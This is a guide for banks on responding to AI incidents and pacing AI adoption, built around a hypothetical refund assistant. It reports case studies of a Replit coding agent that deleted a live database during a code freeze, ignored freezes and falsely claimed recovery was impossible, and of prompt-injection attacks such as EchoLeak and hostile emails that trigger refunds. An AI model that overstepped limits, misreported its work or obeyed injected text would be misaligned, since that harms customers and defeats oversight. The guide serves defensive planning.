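An auditor's report on a supplier would be useful evidence for a bank choosing a model, but these evaluators study questions such as whether a model deceives its developers or undermines their control. Their findings won't show whether a doctored email can make the bank's own assistant pay out $200. The bank should ask which model version the auditor examined, what the supplier withheld, and whether the auditor could publish without the supplier's approval.

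## Responding to incidents

When refunds of exactly $200 start going to new accounts at five in the morning, bank staff have to decide whether to switch off the refund tool, probably before anyone knows the cause. Most of the procedures banks already have for security incidents also suit AI systems. The main changes are in how staff look for the cause and check a repair.

### The stages of a response

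The usual American reference is NIST's SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The 2012 edition described incident response as an occasional cycle run by a separate team, with recovery usually finished in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition spreads the work across six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect run continuously and include preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. Staff share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for recovery to finish.

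The guide covers all kinds of cybersecurity incidents and has no separate procedure for AI. In May 2026, Nelson was still asking in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which incidents would justify new guidance.

In October, three US agencies published a document specifically about AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that it may also apply to firms that deploy them. It is voluntary and has five stages:

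| Stage | What the agencies recommend | What the example bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit agents' access, build a fast way to stop them, define severity levels and run drills | Name the people who may suspend the assistant, and have them practise |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and validate and secure the monitors | Send test attacks and see whether anyone gets an alert |
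| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down undesired activity | Save the email, logs and versions, and turn off the refund tool |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes | Attack the repaired system, then reapprove it |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly | Tell affected customers, the supplier and any authority the law requires |

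The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed those. A refund that the assistant issues because of a hostile email is therefore a cybersecurity incident, while one it issues against its instructions with no attacker involved could be a control incident. Staff often can't tell at first which kind of incident they are handling, so the bank needs one plan for both.

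Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on operations and data, and how easily the firm can recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. The firm should usually deal with a refund tool that is still paying a fraudster before a larger theft that ended yesterday.

They also divide communication into four kinds: coordinating the response, formally notifying those affected, informing the public, and sharing what the firm has learned with others. Sharing is usually voluntary, but it means a fraudster's email will work at fewer banks.

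### Where the ordinary procedure needs changing

Engineers often investigate a software fault by repeating the input until the fault reappears. This is unreliable for the assistant because its replies to the same input vary. If a hostile email works one time in 20, the team needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrongful refund. The supplier may also have changed the model since the attack. Staff should therefore contain the attack before trying to reproduce it, and rely mainly on records made at the time.

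The cause may also lie outside the software. After an ordinary break-in, staff search for malicious programs and stolen passwords. An attack on the assistant can come from a sentence in an attachment and leave every program intact. Staff then have to remove that attachment from everywhere the assistant might read it again, including mailboxes, search indexes and stored notes. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them, but a virus scanner won't detect a sentence in plain English. The bank has to search for the text itself and list every conversation in which the assistant read it.

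A repair can also be too narrow. If engineers block only the exact wording of the email, the fraudster can reword it. SP 800-61r3 distinguishes an emergency workaround for a few hours, a temporary one for perhaps two weeks, and a permanent solution. At the bank, blocking the email would be an emergency workaround, and turning off the refund tool a temporary one. A permanent solution might be the narrower refund tool, which refunds only fees the bank has charged. Adding "ignore hidden instructions" to the assistant's instructions should never count as permanent.

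### Containment choices

| Choice | What it stops | Business cost | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the refund tool | New refunds by the assistant | About 500 requests a day go to staff, or 33 hours of work | The owner or the on-call security analyst |
| Make the assistant read-only | Refunds, stored notes and outgoing emails | The same, plus a backlog of unanswered emails | The owner or the on-call security analyst |
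| Return to an earlier version | Faults introduced by an update | The loss of recent features and security fixes | The owner or the security duty manager, once an engineer confirms that the old version still runs |
| Shut the assistant down | Everything the assistant does | 50,000 conversations a day go to the telephone queue | The owner or the security duty manager, acting alone |

The right response depends on the harm. Removing the refund tool does not stop a leak of account records, and neither does read-only access if the attacker receives the records in the chat. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the fault, but a hostile email may work on both versions.

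If the bank shut the assistant down completely, replacing it would take 5,000 staff hours a day at six minutes per conversation, or 625 people working eight hours each. Most customers would have to wait. The bank should still shut the assistant down if it is exposing customers' records and staff cannot stop the leak with a narrower measure.

Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises firms to prepare a decision tree for containment that includes the cost of doing nothing. Suppose an attack produces five $200 refunds an hour, so leaving the tool on during a two-hour investigation costs $2,000. Turning it off for eight hours sends about 167 requests to staff, who need 11 hours to handle them. At $40 an hour, that costs about $440. Turning the tool off before investigating is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of a real attack is above 22%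 (440/2,000).

Senior leaders often keep the authority to shut down critical services. They should delegate it before an incident, because they may not be reachable at five in the morning. A fast response matters even more when the attacker also uses AI, and CISA has called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

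Software can also contain some attacks without waiting for staff. For example, the bank could set its refund software to turn off the assistant's access after ten refunds of more than $190 in an hour. An attacker could trigger this rule on purpose to disrupt the service, so staff need a quick way to check whether an alarm is false. A patient fraudster could also avoid triggering the rule by making fewer than ten such refunds an hour.

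### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email that made Copilot expose a user's data, without the user clicking anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers studied Copilot for about three months before they found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had finished the repair. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the time Microsoft needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability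 to them.

The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that Copilot's default settings left most organisations exposed, and that an attacker could have taken anything in the model's input, including chat history and files Copilot had fetched. Organisations could have reduced the risk by labelling sensitive data or setting Copilot to ignore outside emails.

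Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to install anything. But customers had no public warning between January and June, so they had no reason to start their own incident response. Only limits they had already set could have protected them during those months.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, points to the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, whatever the email says, but fixing one route leaves others for attackers to find. Microsoft has since disclosed and fixed further Copilot flaws that could expose information, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and a command-injection flaw, CVE-2026-42824. The published records are too brief to show how closely these resemble EchoLeak.

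Model validation would probably have missed EchoLeak. A validator who tested whether Copilot summarised emails accurately would have found nothing wrong, because the flaw did not affect harmless emails. Even a good red team might have missed it, since specialists needed three months to find it. But a customer's security reviewer could have seen from the list of data sources that strangers' emails and confidential files went into the same model. That was reason enough to exclude outside emails for staff who handled the most sensitive files.

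### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, used it in July 2025 to build an application. The account from SaaStr, The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) and the posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) give this sequence:

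- **12 July.** Lemkin described building a prototype in a few hours and was delighted with it.
- **18 July.** Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent wrote that restoring it was impossible, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and it worked.
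- **20 July.** The agent broke another freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones.

The harm was possible because the agent's development work and the live application shared one database. The freeze was only text in the agent's instructions. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, none of which could block a command. The agent's false answer about the rollback then nearly prevented the recovery. The rollback function covered database changes, according to a description quoted by The Stack.

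Lemkin's post reporting the deletion also mentioned an earlier warning sign, the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". Under the October guidance, these earlier violations would count as near-misses if they carried a foreseeable risk of this kind, and organisations should set criteria for recognising near-misses. Investigating the first violation might have revealed the shared database before the agent deleted anything.

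Replit's fix was better than adding another warning. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application has its own live database, which later development work does not directly change. Replit also announced a planning-only mode and gave the agent access to documentation about recovery. SaaStr had reservations about the planning mode, which did not seem to enforce a true code freeze.

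Model validation could have caught part of this. A validator would probably have judged the agent unreliable, because it repeatedly ignored instructions and, as Lemkin reported, created 4,000 records of fictional people. But testing the quality of its code would not have revealed that one command could erase live data. An ordinary technology review would have revealed that risk by checking which database the agent could write to.

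### An exercise with wrongful refunds

The example bank can rehearse its response on a copy of its systems, with invented customers and money. In the exercise, the assistant has the broad refund tool and a rolling cap of $20,000 a day. Honest refunds total $15,000 a day and are spread evenly through the day. A fraudster with many accounts hides instructions in email attachments. The text detector misses the instructions, and the fraudster obtains five $200 refunds an hour.

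A facilitator reveals events as they happen and records how long the team takes. One run might go as follows:

| Time | Event | Response | Known wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | The attack begins | None, because no alarm sounds | 0 |
| 03:00 | The refunds continue | None | 5 |
| 04:00 | The refunds continue | None | 10 |
| 05:00 | A payments alarm reports many $200 refunds to new accounts | The on-call analyst finds no fees behind them, declares an incident and blocks the senders | 15 |
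| 06:00 | Refunds have continued through other addresses | The analyst revokes the refund key, and an engineer confirms that the refund software rejects a test request | 20 |
| 07:00 | The owner joins | Staff save the evidence, search for similar attachments and find two more refunds, paid on Thursday at 14:00 | 22 |
| 08:00 | One replay of an email produces no refund | The red team replays it 40 times, and six replays produce a refund | 22 |
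| 09:00 | Some of the money is still in the fraudster's accounts | Payments staff freeze the accounts and recover nine refunds | 22 |
| 10:00 | The legal team asks whether the fraudster saw other customers' records | Staff check the logs and make any notifications the law requires | 22 |
| Monday 18:00 | A narrower refund tool passes the red team's tests | Model validation and security approve its return | 22 |

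Time to detect runs from the first wrongful refund until somebody declares an incident. At 06:00 on Saturday it appears to be three hours, but the two refunds from Thursday raise it to 39 hours. To avoid this kind of mistake, Nelson and colleagues advise responders to look for signs of an incident beyond the targets they already know. Time to contain, from the declaration until the refunds stop, is one hour.

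The total loss includes more than the theft:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | 22 × $200 | $4,400 |
| Money recovered | 9 × $200 | −$1,800 |
| Refund requests handled by staff for 60 hours | 1,250 requests × 4 minutes, at $40 an hour | $3,333 |
| Investigation and repair | 60 hours at $100 | $6,000 |
| **Total** | | **$11,933** |

The unrecovered refunds are only about a fifth of the total, but slow containment still does harm because each additional hour costs $1,000 in refunds. At 07:00 the fraudster would also have used up the $5,000 that honest refunds leave under the cap, and honest customers' requests would have started going to staff.

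The analyst lost most of an hour by blocking senders first. Revoking the key at 05:10 would have prevented about four refunds, or $800. An alarm at 03:00 would have saved more, since ten refunds went out between then and 05:00. The bank should change the alarm and the instructions for on-call staff, then run the exercise again with a different attack. At least one run should take place at night, and in another the facilitator could announce that the owner is unreachable or that revoking the key has failed.

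### Signs of an unready team

A bank may have a fallback that nobody has tested. For example, the plan might send refund requests to a team that has no access to the refund software. An auditor can ask when the last successful test was and how long it took. If nobody knows, the bank can test the fallback by sending all refund requests to staff for an hour on an ordinary weekday. Staff should not ask the agent whether a fallback exists, as Lemkin's recovery shows.

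Teams can easily overlook missing logs until they need them for an investigation. When the auditor asks the team to reconstruct a refund from its records, the time taken also matters, because a team that needs two days for one refund will struggle to trace 20 during an attack. SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a firm could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only report that it had found no evidence of tampering. The bank needs protected logs to prove that no tampering occurred.

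To check that the on-call analyst can turn off the refund tool, somebody can telephone at night and ask who is allowed to do so. The analyst should answer "I can" and then turn the tool off on the test system. It is a bad sign if the analyst has to find a manager, or has permission but no working login. Analysts also hesitate if the bank has punished a colleague for a false alarm, so the policy should protect anyone who suspends a service in good faith.

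SANS asks whether a firm's plan covers an incident that starts at a vendor, including whom to call, what to request and what the firm owes its customers. It also asks whether the firm has rehearsed for two severe incidents happening in the same week. If the bank's plan relies on the same engineer for both incidents, the bank needs to train another one.

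## Matching the pace of adoption to the capacity to defend

Every AI system the bank releases adds to the reviews, alerts and repairs that the same few people have to handle. If releases outpace hiring and training, reviews get shorter, alerts go unread and known flaws go unfixed. The bank needs to know how much work these people can do before it decides how fast to deploy AI.

### Measuring defensive capacity

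Defensive capacity is the amount of testing, monitoring and repair a team can do in a given period. A bank can measure most of it with figures it already has.

| Measure | How to count it | Example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Review days | Working days a month that testers and validators have left for reviewing new systems | 60 |
| Alert hours | Hours a day that analysts have for investigating alerts | 8 |
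| Time to fix | Days from confirming a flaw until the repair passes its retest | 15 on average |

These figures should come from recent timesheets, because figures based on an organisation chart would be too high. The example bank's five reviewers have about 100 working days a month between them, but leave, meetings, retests and incidents take up 40 of those days.

The defensive capacity that runs out first limits the pace of adoption. The refund assistant's alerts take about 2.6 hours a day to handle, so eight hours a day for alerts is enough for three systems like it. A fourth would leave some alerts unread, even if the reviewers had weeks to spare.

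Time to fix determines how many flaws are open at once:

average number of open flaws = flaws confirmed per month × months to fix each one

A bank that finds eight new flaws a month and takes half a month to fix each has four open flaws on average. If it doubles its systems and the flaws double too, it will have at least eight open, and probably more, because the same engineers will have twice as many repairs and each one will wait longer. The bank should also track the age of its oldest serious flaw, since the average repair time can look good even when one flaw has been open for five months.

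### Twenty use cases a month

Suppose the bank's business teams submit 20 use cases a month and each review takes five days. With 60 reviewer-days a month, the reviewers clear 12, so the backlog grows by eight a month and reaches 96 after a year. A team that submits a use case at that point will wait eight months for its review to start.

Reviewing each case according to its risk tier makes the work fit:

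| Tier | Cases a month | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| High | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| **All** | **20** | | **59** |

Total review time falls from 100 days to 59, even though high-tier systems now get nine days instead of five. But the bank has to start before the backlog builds up. Ninety-six waiting cases with the same mix need about 283 review days, which would take over 23 years at one spare day a month.

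A plan that uses 59 of 60 days is also fragile. One additional high-tier case brings the month to 68 days. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random and the time each one needs varies widely. If ρ is the share of capacity in use, the average number of cases waiting or under review is

ρ / (1 − ρ)

At 59/60 of capacity the queue is 59 cases, or about three months of submissions, compared with four cases at 80%. The model overstates the queue for a bank that can schedule submissions, but it shows why a team with no slack builds up long queues even when it can handle its average workload.

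The 59 days do not include reapproving systems already in use. If each live system needs one review day a year on average, the 240 systems released in the first year will need 20 days a month, leaving 40 days, enough for about 13 new cases. At 720 live systems, reapprovals would take all 60 days. Retiring systems that few people use is therefore one of the easier ways to make room for new ones.

Most of the saving comes from spending one day instead of five on each of 12 cases, so the main danger is putting a high-risk case in the low tier. Suppose 5% of the year's 144 low-tier cases, or about seven, are really high-risk. If reviewers would notice the mistake 80% of the time in a five-day review and 30% of the time in a one-day review, tiering would make them miss three to four more of these cases a year. It would save 492 review days, worth about $394,000 at $800 a day, so it is worthwhile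 unless each additional missed system costs the bank more than about $109,000 on average. A faulty drafting tool probably wouldn't cost that much, but a tool that can open every customer's account might.

The bank could check the 5% figure by fully reviewing a random sample of low-tier cases. But its one spare day a month is enough for only three such reviews a year, and the chance that at least one of them would turn up a misfiled case is only 14%. Automatically comparing every low-tier system's live keys with its inventory entry is a better use of the time.

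### Choosing a release policy

| Policy | Effect on the defenders' work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Few or no reviews | Staff and suppliers get round it |
| Release quota | A fixed maximum each month | Treats small and large reviews alike if it counts releases |
| Conditional release with narrow permissions | Shorter first reviews, with more work later for some systems | Temporary conditions may become permanent or lapse unnoticed |
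| Automatic slowdown | Work stops growing once a threshold is passed | People may hide incidents to avoid triggering it |

A ban makes sense for actions that could cause damage the bank couldn't repair, such as an agent changing its own permissions. A ban on all AI is harder to justify, because it doesn't stop fraudsters from using AI against the bank, and a supplier can add an AI feature to software the bank already owns.

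A quota of 12 releases a month matches review capacity if each review takes five days. Under the tiered plan, however, 12 drafting tools need 12 days of review, while 12 refund assistants need 108. Project teams will also learn to combine three uses into one application to stay within the quota. The bank can avoid both problems by setting the quota in review days instead of releases. A division with 15 days a month could spend them on one high-tier system and six low-tier ones.

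With conditional release, the example assistant might start by answering logged-in customers, with read-only access to their own accounts. That version needs four review days instead of nine, and it cannot lose money through refunds. If the bank later adds the refund tool, the two reviews together may take longer than one full review, but the bank can choose when to do the second. Ordinary software has to enforce the narrow permissions, and the approval should expire after, say, 90 days unless somebody renews it. Ninety days without incidents is not a good reason to add refunds, because the assistant could not issue them during that period.

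An automatic slowdown takes effect without a meeting. The bank might adopt these rules:

- If unreviewed work exceeds 60 review days, no new high-tier system goes live until it falls below 30.
- If alerts wait more than a day for five days running, no new system that generates alerts goes live.
- If a serious flaw stays open for more than 30 days, the owner of that system cannot release anything else.

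The lower restart threshold in the first rule stops the bank from switching between pause and release every few days. With five-day reviews, the backlog grows by 40 days of work a month, so the rule would take effect in the second month. Without it, the bank would discover 96 waiting cases at the end of the year.

Incident counts are harder to use as a threshold, because if three reported incidents halt all releases, people have a reason not to report the third. The bank can instead use measures that project teams don't control, such as wrongful refunds found in the payments ledger or the share of red-team attacks that analysts notice. Repairs and most defensive tools should be exempt from any slowdown. If executives override a pause, the bank should record who made the decision and why.

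Conditional release is probably the best default for most banks, with an automatic slowdown if demand still exceeds what the defenders can handle. A ban can then cover the few actions that are too dangerous at any pace.

### Unapproved use as a cost of delay

Employees who are waiting for an approved tool can often open a free one in a browser. The American Banker commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that in any bank, somebody is already using a personal AI tool on a work laptop without approval. It gives no figures, so a bank has to measure its own unapproved use.

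Suppose 200 employees at a bank want a drafting tool and 15% of them use personal accounts while they wait. If each of these 30 people pastes in five customer emails every working day, about 3,150 emails a month go to a supplier that has no contract with the bank, and nobody at the bank logs them. An eight-month wait would expose about 25,000 emails. A one-day review of an approved drafting tool would prevent most of this.

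The bank can account for this cost when it decides which cases to review first. For each case, it estimates what a month's delay costs, including unapproved use and lost savings, and divides that by the number of review days required. Reviewing the cases with the highest results first keeps the total cost of waiting as low as possible. If delay costs $6,000 a month for the drafting tool and $27,000 for the refund assistant, and their reviews take one day and nine days, the results are $6,000 and $3,000 per review day. The drafting tool should go first, even though delaying the refund assistant costs more per month.

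Under this ordering, employees may notice that using a tool without approval moves it up the queue. The bank should block the riskiest unapproved tools as well as speed up the approved ones, and it should announce when it will decide.

### Adoption and readiness in 2026

Security teams have adopted AI quickly. In a global SANS survey of IT and security professionals, active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in one year, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. The article reports that wider deployment led to more failures and that confidence in the tools lagged behind their use. The World Economic Forum's *New Report Shows How AI Gives Cybersecurity Competitive Advantage* (2026) also found that 77% of organisations use AI in their cyber operations. The underlying report, *Empowering Defenders* (2026), adds that the pace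 and depth of adoption vary considerably.

In a 2026 survey about the security of US federal agencies, reported by the government technology publication MeriTalk, 90% of respondents said attackers were adopting AI faster than defenders, yet 48% said their own defences were keeping pace. Another 31% said they were losing ground, reacting to events, or unsure.

All of these figures are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and those who bought a security tool have some reason to speak well of it. The surveys also cover AI that helps defenders, not AI that answers customers. They do suggest that organisations find it easier to buy security tools than to become confident in them.

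The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined both attack and defence in *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026). It found that AI makes traditional attacks faster, more precise and larger in scale, and that attackers are starting to use agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. One example is a malware laboratory investigated in June 2026, where agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them against different security products and reported the results.

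In another case in February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. A bank that spends all its review days on new AI systems instead of old passwords could be breached the same way. The OCC's spring *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) recommends multi-factor authentication and timely software updates against attacks that use AI.

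GAO found that generative AI helps defenders find flaws in source code and search large amounts of network data. Experts told the agency that cost, a shortage of skills, outdated frameworks and integration difficulties held defenders back. The AI tools can also give attackers more targets.

The report lists 16 policy options without recommending any. Several resemble the release policies above. Policymakers could require a person to authorise consequential actions, keep a rule-based or manual fallback for critical security functions, or restrict autonomous systems with unpredictable outputs until they are certified. The last option would be hard to carry out soon because GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so certifiers would have little to test against.

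The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about measurement and expects AI to favour attackers in the near term. It still supports faster adoption of AI defences, because human defenders could not match the scale of autonomous attacks. The American Banker commentary makes a similar argument about Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws very quickly. If a bank's validation rules, written for credit models, prevent it from using such tools, it faces the same attackers with weaker defences.

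Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to defensive tools. A tool that searches a copy of the bank's code for flaws reads no customer emails and cannot pay anyone, so it may need only a short review. A bank can therefore adopt such tools quickly and still be slow to adopt agents that read text from strangers.

### Repair under time pressure

Finding flaws faster helps only if engineers can repair them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest designed for automatic repair. In its August 2025 final, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws but patched only 43 of those, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. A bank would also need to check that each patch had not broken a payment system.

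The October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, required repairs on a much larger scale. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

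By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Quick repairs may have prevented it, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. The outcome alone doesn't show which.

Limiting access gave the affected organisations time to install the fixes but made the service worse for a while. A bank can prepare for the same choice by listing which of its systems use PHP and deciding who may take each one offline. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that leaders should treat this kind of repair as a high priority because attackers will probably soon have models that find previously unknown flaws.

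Emergency repairs also take people away from planned reviews. If three of the example bank's reviewers each spend three days on a repair, the month's work rises from 59 days to 68, which exceeds the 60 available. The bank could keep 10 of those 60 days free for emergencies. To make room, it could release two of the month's three high-tier systems with narrower permissions. This would move them to the middle tier and save five days on each, reducing the planned work to 49 days.

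### Can AI do some of the reviewing?

An obvious way to increase capacity is to give some of the review work to an agent. Banks that try this may credit the agent with savings that come from ordinary automation. If staff used to compare documents by hand, and the bank puts the documents in a database, adds automatic tests and then adds an agent, these changes together may save many hours even if the agent contributes nothing.

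*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to measure what an AI agent adds to model validation beyond ordinary automation. The bank first compares manual validation with an automated workflow that contains no language model. It then adds one agent task to that workflow and credits the agent only with detecting faults that the fixed tests missed. It separately counts the hours the agent saves in explaining or writing up known faults.

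The experiment used six versions of an invented credit scorecard, with five planted faults. The fixed tests found three of them. One of the two they missed was in a developer's note, which described the scorecard's estimates as acceptable although one group of customers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected.

Ahmadi Achachlouei then scored five scripted programs, each imitating a way an agent might behave. A "parrot" that only repeated the test results got credit for three of the five faults under ordinary scoring, and for neither of the two remaining faults under the new method. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a fixed check that caught the fault in the developer's note, the unchanged parrot's ordinary score rose to four out of five.

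The experiment used no language model, so it supports the scoring method but doesn't show whether agents help. It also shows that such a test can easily mislead, because earlier versions of the test software passed all their own checks despite containing nine defects in total.

The paper also gives a break-even formula. Let C be the fixed cost of adding the agent, N the number of reviews that will use it, c the additional cost per review apart from staff time, and r the cost of an hour of staff time. The agent pays for itself if the hours it saves per review, after people have checked and corrected its work, exceed

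h* = (C/N + c) / r

With C = $100,000, c = $100 and r = $150, the agent must save over 67 hours per review if the bank does 10 reviews, and 14 hours if it does 50. At the example bank's 240 reviews a year, the threshold is about 3.4 hours. For the 36 high-tier reviews alone, which take 72 hours each, the threshold is about 19 hours.

The bank should therefore automate its fixed tests first and measure the agent against them. Ahmadi Achachlouei also rules out letting the agent waive tests or approve models. The documents the agent reads come from the developers whose models are under review, and any of them could contain a planted instruction to report no problems.

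### The dispute over supervisory pressure

US regulators have warned banks about moving too slowly as well as too fast. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2025), published in December, said that investing too little in new technology may create material risks to a bank's long-term performance and even its viability, and that old systems can bring security weaknesses and outages. By spring 2026, the agency was describing banks' use of generative and agentic AI as "measured", mostly in tools for productivity and customer experience, with people accountable for the results. In its autumn report, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Flags Credit, Market, Compliance and Operational Risks* (2026), the OCC saw opportunities for efficiency and better internal controls, but also greater concerns about cybersecurity and fraud when attackers use advanced AI.

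The warning about underinvestment is reasonable, but a bank can't use it alone to decide which systems to buy. Replacing an unsupported server and giving an AI agent access to payments are both investments in technology, but only replacing the server clearly makes the bank safer.

Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, reported in July that the European Central Bank had given banks, including the European units of several large American banks, until 31 October to fix gaps in their defences against AI-driven attacks. On 29 September, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents, while supervisors should adjust their oversight to a bank's size and complexity, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*.

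Two weeks later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models. The questions covered Chinese technology, agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing for better recovery plans. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it also describes a public case in which an attacker probably used AI agents against South Korean banks, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

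At the same time, US agencies were limiting what examiners can do about the answers. On 27 August the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule, which took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It sets two standards, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains:

- **Enforcement for an unsafe or unsound practice.** The practice must depart from prudent operation. It must also be likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or have already harmed the bank's finances materially.
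- **A "matter requiring attention", the formal criticism that examiners issue.** It is enough that such harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or foreseeable conditions. Examiners can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law.

For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer an informal "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies on 23 October to rescind the rule and a similar Federal Reserve policy. *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* (Bracken, 2026) reports her argument that the new standards may stop examiners from acting on weak security until a serious attack is likely. She argues that AI makes this worse because fast-changing threats make it hard to estimate how likely an attack is. In February, before the recent AI incidents,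 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published the same objection to the word "likely" in the proposed rule.

The agencies reply that examiners should prioritise material financial risks over policies, processes and documentation. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, adds that the rule could reduce overreach by examiners and make supervision more consistent, but expects the result to depend on how the agencies apply it. The argument has some merit. If the example bank's reviewers spend 10 days a month answering criticisms of their paperwork, they have 50 left for finding flaws.

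Warren's letter somewhat understates what examiners can still do, because they need only a reasonable expectation of harm to issue a matter requiring attention. The rule also lowers the threshold for material harm as a bank's risks grow. But it counts only financial harm, which is a problem for AI security. If the example bank has $3 billion in capital, even the uncapped worst case of $10 million in refunds in one day is only a third of 1% of that capital. A leak of customers' addresses might cost the bank less and still do lasting harm to the customers. Examiners could issue a formal criticism if the leak broke a banking-related law, but only after the addresses had leaked.

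Neither side has measured whether formal criticism reduces successful attacks. Until somebody does, a bank shouldn't treat a lack of criticism from its examiner as evidence that it is adopting AI at a safe pace. Its board can ask every month for the review backlog, the number of unread alerts and the age of the oldest serious flaw, and can pause releases without waiting for the examiner if these measures get worse.
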